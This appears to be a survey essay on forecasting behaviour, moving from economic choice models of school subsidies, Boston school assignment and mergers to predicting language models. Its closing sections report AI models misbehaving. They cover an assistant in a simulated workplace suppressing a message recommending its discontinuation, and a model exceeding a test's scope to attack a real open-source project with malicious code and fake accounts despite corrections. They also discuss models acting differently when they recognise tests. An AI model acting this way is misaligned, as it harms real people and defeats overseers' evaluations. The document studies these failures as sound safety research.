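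The comparison included too few boys to show how inaccurate the forecast for them was, with only 262 in subsidised villages and 182 in control villages. A rough 95% interval around the estimate of 3.8 points runs from −4.5 to 12, and it would be wider if boys in the same village tend to behave alike. In the full experiment, which included families with land, boys responded about as much as girls.

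The forecast also wasn't blind. Todd had already worked on an analysis of the experiment's results, although the model was fitted without them.

Todd and Wolpin then used the model to predict the effects of subsidies that the experiment hadn't tried. They simulated ending the payments for the early grades, since nearly all young children were already in school, and spending the money on larger payments for later grades. In the simulation, this raised the programme's effect on years of schooling by about a quarter at the same cost. Another group of economists also found a large benefit, using a model with a quite different structure. Their agreement is encouraging, but both groups fitted their models to data from the same programme.

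A nationwide subsidy could also change children's wages, which the forecast assumes stay fixed. If fewer children work, employers may have to pay more for those who do. Todd and Wolpin calculated that a 25% rise in children's wages would remove about 15% of the gain in schooling for girls and 31% for boys.

### Boston's new school lists

Boston families apply to public schools by ranking the ones they are allowed to choose from. An algorithm then assigns places in a way that gives families no reason to misstate their preferences. Until 2013, the city had three large zones, and most of a family's options were in its own zone. In 2014, it replaced the zones with a list of schools for each home address, based on distance and the official quality tier of nearby schools. For the average applicant to K1, the first kindergarten year, the change removed 16 schools from their options, added two or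 three and kept nine.

City officials had asked Pathak and Shi to forecast the effects of several proposals, and used their report in choosing the new plan. Pathak and Shi then published forecasts for that plan before families submitted their choices. They say this was the first time since BART that researchers had published a choice model's forecasts before a reform and then checked them.

The logit model estimated how much families cared about features such as distance, test scores and whether a sibling already attended. The rival forecast used a simple rule with nothing to estimate. It assumed families put a child's current school first, then a sibling's school, then any suitable programme for children learning English. After that, they preferred higher-tier schools and, within a tier, closer ones.

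The next table gives the forecasting errors for K1 and for K2, the second kindergarten year. Each figure is the square root of the sum of the squared errors for 14 neighbourhoods. "Access" is a child's chance of getting into a school in the top two tiers if the family ranks those schools first. The last two columns show how the forecasts would have done if Pathak and Shi had known who would apply.

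| Outcome and year | Logit | Simple rule | Logit, actual applicants | Simple rule, actual applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access, K1 (points) | 13 | 26 | 5 | 22 |
| Access, K2 (points) | 15 | 13 | 12 | 22 |
| Distance to school, K1 (miles) | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Distance to school, K2 (miles) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Children without a place, K1 | 22 | 30 | 7 | 8 |
| Children without a place, K2 | 41 | 34 | 14 | 15 |

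The logit model clearly predicted better than the simple rule for K1, but the two did about equally well for K2. Most of the logit model's error came from its inputs. Pathak and Shi expected 1,482 children already in the system to apply for K2, but 2,051 did. They expected 2,196 new applicants, but there were 1,875. They also expected 31% of K2 applicants to qualify for English-learner programmes, but only 15% did, because another city office had changed the language test, which no model of how families choose schools could have predicted.

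The simple rule did well for K2 because its mistakes about applicants partly offset its mistakes about preferences. When it was given the right applicants, its error for K2 access rose from 13 points to 22.

Families' preferences changed little after the reform. When Pathak and Shi refitted the logit model to the choices families made after the reform, its errors for access were 7 and 13 points, no better than the 5 and 12 points of the model fitted to the old choices. This tested whether the choice mechanism stayed the same, because the city had also launched a website that displayed each school's tier, which might have made families care much more about tiers. But fewer than 35% of families put a top-tier school first, while the simple rule had predicted more than half.

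Forecasts were more accurate for groups than for individuals. Even when given the actual applicants, the logit model got the first choice wrong for 54% of K1 applicants, compared with 59% for the simple rule. When it forecast how each neighbourhood's first choices would be divided among schools, it assigned 20% of them to the wrong school, compared with 41% for the rule.

The logit model was also overconfident. Its 95% intervals for the number of K2 children without a place contained the true number in only 14% of neighbourhoods, when they should have done so in about 95%.

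Pathak and Shi examined whether better forecasts might have led the city to choose another plan. Nobody saw how the rejected plans would have worked, so the best available guide was the refitted logit model with the actual applicants. By this standard, the original type of forecast put 16% of pairs of plans in the wrong order, and the simple rule 32%. The old logit model got only 5% wrong when it used the actual applicants. This comparison favours the logit model, because the standard is a logit model too, but it suggests that errors about who applies were large enough to affect the decision.

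### Air fares and other failures

Competition authorities often have to forecast how a merger will affect prices. A common method combines a random-utility model of customers with the assumption that each firm sets the prices that maximise its profit. For example, if two airlines fly the same route and one raises its fare, some of its passengers switch to the other. After a merger, the combined firm keeps those passengers, so it has more reason to raise fares.

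In a 2006 article, Craig Peters compared forecasts of this kind with what happened to fares after several US airline mergers in the 1980s, and found that the forecasts were generally inaccurate. Much of the error seemed to come from how the airlines were modeled, for example because their costs changed or they didn't compete as the model assumed. A forecast of fares needs the right model of the airlines as well as the passengers. In Boston, by contrast, the city had set the rules and the assignment algorithm was known exactly.

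Another failed prediction concerned how cash from the PROGRESA programme would affect food spending by poor families in Mexican cities. Families usually spend a smaller share of their budget on food as they get richer, so a model that treated the programme only as extra income predicted that this share would fall, but it rose. According to Todd and Wolpin's survey, the researchers suspected that this happened because the programme paid women, which may have given them more say in how the household spent its income. In households headed by single women, where the payment couldn't shift control from a husband to a wife, the relationship between income and food spending stayed stable.

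A model can also work in one place and fail in another. In Canada, researchers fitted a model of job search to people on welfare and forecast the effect of a temporary wage subsidy. The forecast of how many would move into work was very good in British Columbia but too high in New Brunswick. The model matched the New Brunswick results only when the researchers assumed a higher cost of looking for a job there.

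The survey covers more than twenty studies, and some of the forecasts were accurate. In India, for example, economists fitted a model to teachers whose pay depended on attendance and successfully forecast the attendance of teachers on fixed pay. Todd and Wolpin conclude that testing models on held-out groups makes their forecasts more credible. But they find no consensus on which models to use or which group to hold out, and they expect researchers to learn only gradually which models suit which programmes. The survey can't give a reliable success rate, because researchers may be less likely to publish a model that failed.

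Some programmes also have features that people's earlier behaviour can't reveal. If people are ashamed to claim a benefit, a model fitted only to people who were never offered it will overestimate how many will claim. Researchers can estimate the effect of shame from people who were offered the benefit and turned it down, but then they can't hold that group out to test the forecast.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

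Researchers have begun to use language models to predict how people would respond to a new price, message or policy. This is much cheaper than a survey and doesn't require them to specify a utility function. The obvious method is to describe a customer and a product, change the price in the description, and see how often the model predicts that the customer would buy.

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023), George Gui and Olivier Toubia point out that when an LLM simulates a customer, changing the price in the prompt can also change what the model infers about details the prompt leaves out. From a high price, it may infer a better product, a richer customer or more expensive competitors. These unstated details act as confounders, so the answers are closer to P(buy | price) than to P(buy | do(price)), which the researcher wants.

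The bus town shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a language model has learned the boarding rule perfectly, and we ask it about a town where the fare is 2. It assumes that driving costs 3 and correctly predicts that half the commuters will ride. We then change the fare in the prompt to 3. The model infers that the city is expensive and assumes that driving costs 4. Half the commuters would ride there too, so the fare appears to have no effect. In the original town, raising the fare to 3 would have cut ridership from a half to a quarter.

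Better training wouldn't fully solve this problem, because the prompt is ambiguous. Even a perfect forecaster would have to guess which town we meant. We could state the cost of driving in the prompt, but there may be dozens of other details to specify. Gui and Toubia also found that details stated in a prompt can get too much weight in the model's answers. They got more promising results by telling the model how the experiment was designed, for example that the researcher was varying the price while everything else stayed the same.

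The problem should be smaller when a language model forecasts a survey experiment, because the human participants also have to fill in whatever the text leaves out. Luke Hewitt and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024) by asking GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments, which had measured 476 effects. The correlation between the forecast and actual effects was 0.85, at least as good as that of human forecasters. For unpublished studies that couldn't have been in the training data, it was 0.90. But a high correlation mainly shows that a forecaster can tell which effects will be larger, and it would be just as high if every forecast were twice the true effect.

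In *General Social Agents* (2025), Benjamin Manning and John Horton tested how well a language model could predict people's choices in new games. They designed more than 880,000 games, so that there would be no earlier record of how people played them, and registered their plan in advance. They used people's choices in a few related games to write instructions for the model, then had it forecast how people would play 1,500 of the new games, chosen at random. On average, its forecasts were more accurate than those from game-theoretic equilibria, a model of players who reason only a few steps ahead, and the same language model without the instructions.

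Forecasting particular people is harder. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues gave a language model extensive information about each member of a survey panel and asked it to answer as that person would. Across 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their digital twins' answers averaged only about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's did. The personal information helped the model predict how people would differ from one another but did little to improve its forecasts of the average answer.

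## How well have such predictions worked for AI systems?

Boston could adopt only one of its school plans, so nobody saw how the same families would have chosen under the others. Researchers who study a language model, by contrast, can run the same network thousands of times on the same text with one chosen change. Because they choose the change, no hidden common cause can link it to the model's response.

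The hard part is knowing which features of a situation to change. McFadden's team knew that commuters care about cost and travel time, but nobody has a similar list for a language model, and the features that matter can be strange. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short program. In 26 of 30 responses, it claimed that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9, although the true range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 response in 30 contained the mistake. A model's goals can be just as unclear, as with the maze agent that followed the floor.

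In some studies, researchers write down an equation for a model's choices, estimate it from part of the data and use it to forecast the rest, as economists did in Boston. In others, a person or another language model forecasts, without such an equation, what the model would do if its input were different. Accurate forecasts in this second group show that the system is predictable, but they don't test any structural causal model. These studies call the changed input a counterfactual, but in Pearl's terms it is usually an intervention, because the model answers the new input with fresh random numbers.

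### Do a model's explanations help to predict it?

Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answers to changed inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured it for 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Their test borrows the counterfactual question and has no causal equations. It has four steps:

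1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar case, for example a patient who differs only in age.
3. An observer, which is another language model, predicts the answer to the second case twice, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the second case, and the researchers score both predictions.

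The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, the normalised gain is 0.10/0.30, or one third.

Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, and averaged the results over five observers. Explanations raised accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. The gain was largest for diabetes diagnosis, at 43%, and smallest for moral dilemmas, at 6%.

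One dilemma shows how an explanation can mislead. GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

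Mayne and colleagues let the two cases in each pair differ in at most two features, because an explanation of one answer is little help in predicting the answer to a very different case. In an example from earlier work, a model's explanation of why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is a comparison of their weights. To predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, an observer also needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. We should therefore expect explanations to be less useful the more a new case differs from the original. Mayne and colleagues reached the same overall conclusion with other limits on the number of differences, but all their tests used fairly similar cases.

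An explanation might also help because it contains sensible ideas about the task, no matter which model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
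| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations did better than the substitutes in every family, which suggests that they contain some information about the model that outsiders lack. But the substitutes provided about nine tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on self-knowledge.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a similar pattern when three smaller models answered questions about a passage of text. Seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning on one question made an observer 18 to 24 percentage points more accurate at predicting its answer to another question about the same passage. A short justification written after the answer added only 3 to 4.5 points. Reasoning from one model, Llama 3, added 24 points when the observer was predicting Llama 3 and an average of 18 when the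 observer was predicting the other models. Much of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage.

Explanations also help some observers more than others. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports an experiment with yes-or-no questions in which explanations raised a weaker observer's accuracy by about 31 points and a stronger one's by about 15. The stronger observer already made better predictions without explanations. Explanations also helped human participants.

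### Explanations of unusual behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues got a much less encouraging result with behaviour like Gemma's mistake about the function. They ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, look for unexpected responses. This second model then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause, and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit.

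The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit raised or lowered the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims were plausible because the investigating model had selected each edit as worth testing. Observers read the original prompt and response and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Claude Opus 4.8, working from the text alone, ranked a true claim about the model Qwen3-8B above a false one about 81% of the time.

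The observers' forecasts didn't improve when they could also read the model's own explanation of its behaviour. This was true of both Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, and with five observers of very different ability.

Karvonen and colleagues then trained both models on tens of thousands of explanations from earlier investigations. The trained models' explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Suppose such an explanation points to the right answer 70% of the time and observers always follow it. An observer who would otherwise be right 60% of the time gains ten percentage points, while one who would be right 80% of the time loses ten.

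Observers also had three tools that translate a network's internal activity into words or labelled features, but none of these improved the forecasts either. The tools usually detected both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question. But among the claims where the feature did cause the behaviour, one tool's descriptions mentioned the causal link for only 0.6%. Observers still had to guess at cause and effect from what appeared together.

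### Why do the results disagree?

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the tasks. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues, the decisions are ordinary and the possible causes are a short list of features, such as age and blood pressure. An explanation only has to indicate which features matter and how. Karvonen and colleagues deliberately selected unexpected behaviour, so the obvious explanation is more likely to be wrong. In one case, a model had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first in the list, the model chose it in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4.

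The strength of the observers may also matter. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their observers were not the most capable models available, and stronger observers have less to gain from explanations. But observer strength can't be the only factor, since the untrained explanations in the other study didn't help even the weakest observers.

A third difference is what the observers knew to begin with. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, they saw a question and a one-word or similarly simple answer. In the other study, they saw a full response, which may already have shown how the model approached the task and left less for an explanation to add. Because the studies differ in all three respects, we can't tell how much each difference contributes.

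In another training experiment, the gains also depended on the task. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for written reasoning that helped an observer predict their answers. In one version, the researchers planted a hint in the question, such as a professor's opinion, and the observer had to predict what the model would answer if the hint were removed. Training improved the observer's score by 35 points in this version, but by only 2 points when the researchers changed the question in more varied ways. Training on hints that favored an answer also did not help with hints against one. The models had mostly learned to report one kind of cause that the researchers already knew about.

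Models can learn to predict their own behaviour more directly. Karvonen and colleagues trained the two Qwen models to answer yes or no to whether a given edit would change their behaviour. On new cases, the Qwen models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8. But a different model trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour just as well, so the skill seems to come from the data rather than from any access Qwen3-8B has to its own workings.

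### Predicting decisions from an inferred belief

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested an explicit model of choice. They asked whether a single number, interpreted as a language model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to many different questions about the same case. Their cases came from three areas:

- whether to test a patient for kidney disease;
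- whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf;
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce a higher average outcome.

They took 500 cases from each area and asked the model 16 questions about each case. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. Some of the decision questions gave a rule, such as to order the test if the probability of disease is above one third. Others gave an equivalent rule as betting odds, or as how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm.

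If z is the model's belief and τ is the threshold in the instructions, the equation is

log-odds of acting = α + β · [log-odds of z − log-odds of τ]

where α is a general tendency to act and β measures how consistently the model follows its belief. Take α = 0, β = 3 and a belief of 60%, which is odds of 1.5. With a threshold of one third, or odds of 0.5, the odds of acting are (1.5/0.5)³ = 27, so the model orders the test 96% of the time. With a threshold of three quarters, or odds of 3, they are (1.5/3)³ = 1/8, and it orders the test 11% of the time.

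This has the same form as the random-utility models that economists use for commuters and families. The belief is a background factor that influences every answer, and the researchers set the threshold.

Smolin and Wilder inferred each belief from the probability questions and predicted the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable language models, the forecasts ordered 80% to 95% of comparisons correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The forecasts remained accurate when the researchers estimated the equation on two of the three areas, or two of the three ways of expressing the rule, and applied it to the third. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number or using a more flexible equation didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

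This is good evidence that an explicit model can predict a language model's decisions in a new area. However, the researchers told the language model which uncertain fact mattered and often what to aim for, so they had to infer only its belief. They also needed several of its answers about each case to predict the rest. The belief is a single probability, which is much simpler than the world models that other researchers have tried to extract from agents' choices. It may also change during a task, since Smolin and Wilder found that models' beliefs shifted as they reasoned.

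*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) explicitly models tendencies such as risk aversion, using an equation that assumes an AI system succeeds at a task when its tendency falls within a certain range. For example, suppose a system that prefers red has to choose the jar with more money. If the red jar holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue jar holds $200, only a strong preference does. The researchers pushed language models towards or away from four such tendencies and estimated the strength of each tendency on one set of tasks. The estimates predicted behaviour on other tasks, and combining them with measures of ability gave better predictions than using either alone. A tendency that researchers have induced may be easier to measure than one that a model already has.

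### What makes a model act against instructions?

Safety researchers want to predict when a model will do things its users or developers wouldn't approve of. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran experiments to study what causes such behavior. They built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could misbehave. In one, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive should see, and one message recommends discontinuing the assistant.

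The researchers varied 12 features of these scenarios independently of one another. Six were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a system that plans how to reach its goals. They included whether the model's goal conflicted with what people wanted and whether anyone would review its actions. The other six included general instructions about how to behave, irrelevant text and the date. The team collected over 600,000 samples from 23 language models and fitted the equation

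log-odds of misbehaving = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

where the F's are the features, the c's are their effects and b is a baseline. If a feature doubles the odds, it raises a rate of 5% to 9.5% and a rate of 50% to 67%.

Strategic and non-strategic features explained about the same amount of the behaviour. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict with that goal, telling it not to act in ways people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflicts, but individual models varied a lot.

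Because the researchers assigned the features at random, these are estimates of causal effects, not just associations. A forecaster can use them to estimate how much the odds will change, but predicting the actual rate also requires a baseline. The baseline differs for each combination of model and workplace, and is unknown for a workplace that hasn't been tested. The study was designed to find which features matter, not to test whether the equation can forecast behaviour in a new workplace.

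Järviniemi and colleagues also had to guard against what they call circular analysis. Models rarely misbehaved in the first versions of the scenarios, so the team had to adjust the scenarios. If researchers keep adjusting a scenario in which a model faces replacement until the model misbehaves, then remove the threat and see less misbehaviour, they might conclude that the model was protecting itself. But they tuned every other detail with the threat in place, so almost any change might have lowered the rate. To reduce this problem, the team tested each adjustment on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models.

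### Replaying a security incident

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, could break into a simulated computer network. The model went outside the network and tried to attack a real open-source project by submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access, its usual cyber safeguards were off, and it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

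Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. If that belief caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by returning the model to the moment before it submitted the malicious code. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers edited this summary by adding up to 16 pieces of information which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then did one of two things:

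- they let the model continue the task, with another program simulating the results of its actions so that nothing reached the real internet;
- they asked it directly about the maintainer and what the task allowed.

The edits changed the model's answers but not its actions. After about four edits, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. These corrections appeared in the model's notes, so the result doesn't show how it would have responded to the same instruction from a user.

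All the models in this experiment except Claude Opus 5.5 (six of seven) often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question's wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

### Why the model's stated judgement failed as a predictor

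A model's answer to a question predicts its actions well only if both depend on the same judgement. Here, the evidence about the maintainer affected the answer but had no visible effect on the action. One reason may be that the question prompted the model to consider possible harm, while nothing in the task did. In the runs where a model attacked, it explicitly considered harm to real people or systems only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model.

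When Mythos 5 did consider who the maintainer was, it often reasoned badly. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They describe this as motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete the task. They also suggest that training may have taught the model to answer direct questions well but not to behave equally well in long tasks. They couldn't test either explanation directly because they didn't know enough about how Anthropic trained the model.

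Even an accurate statement of the model's beliefs would leave out how much weight it gives to avoiding harm compared with finishing its task. The probability judgements that Smolin and Wilder collected predicted decisions very well, perhaps because their questions identified the relevant uncertainty and often specified the consequences of a mistake, whereas Mythos 5 had to work out both for itself.

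To find out how common such attacks are, Järviniemi and colleagues also created 100 simulated scenarios, each with an opportunity to attack an unrelated software project.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
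| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same record, but the last column suggests that they might behave differently if the attack were easier. GPT-5.5 might then go ahead, while Opus 5.5 would still have a reason not to. This forecast relies on the models' written reasoning, which isn't always a reliable guide to what they do. Researchers could test it by removing the obstacles in the simulation.

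### When a system recognises a test

A forecast based on tests assumes that the system will follow the same policy in real use. This assumption can fail even if the network does not change, because a system that recognises tests can behave differently when it suspects it is in one. In effect, it has one policy for tests and another for everything else, and test results mostly reflect the first.

Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects a safety test, but attacks 30% of the time when it thinks the situation is real. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will attack in 3% of them. If it suspects a test in 10% of real situations, it will attack in 27% of all real situations. A model that attacks 3% of the time regardless of what it suspects would have the same test score but be far safer.

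The institute's results may contain an error of this kind. Only 2% of Mythos 5's 100-scenario runs contained reasoning that it might be in a safety test. The share was far higher for the later Anthropic models, which attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

A model that suspects its surroundings are simulated may instead be more willing to attack, because it expects no one to get hurt. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its rate of 32% may be higher than it would be in a real setting. The researchers left the model out of the incident replays for this reason. But a model can be wrong about being in a simulation, as Mythos 5 was in July, so the institute recommends taking harmful behaviour in tests seriously even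 when the model says that nothing is real.

Looking only at runs in which the model doesn't mention a test may not fully correct for recognition, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a safety test 45% of the time, although the question may have prompted some of those answers. The runs without any mention may also differ in other ways, such as having more realistic scenarios.

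Without such a correction, the test score puts only loose limits on real behaviour. If a model recognises 90% of its tests as tests and attacks in 3% of all tests, its attack rate in the unrecognised ones could be anything from 0 to 30%, because all or none of the attacks may have happened in those tests. If it recognises 99 tests out of 100, only one run shows what it does when it treats the situation as real, so a perfect score is almost no evidence about how it will behave in use.
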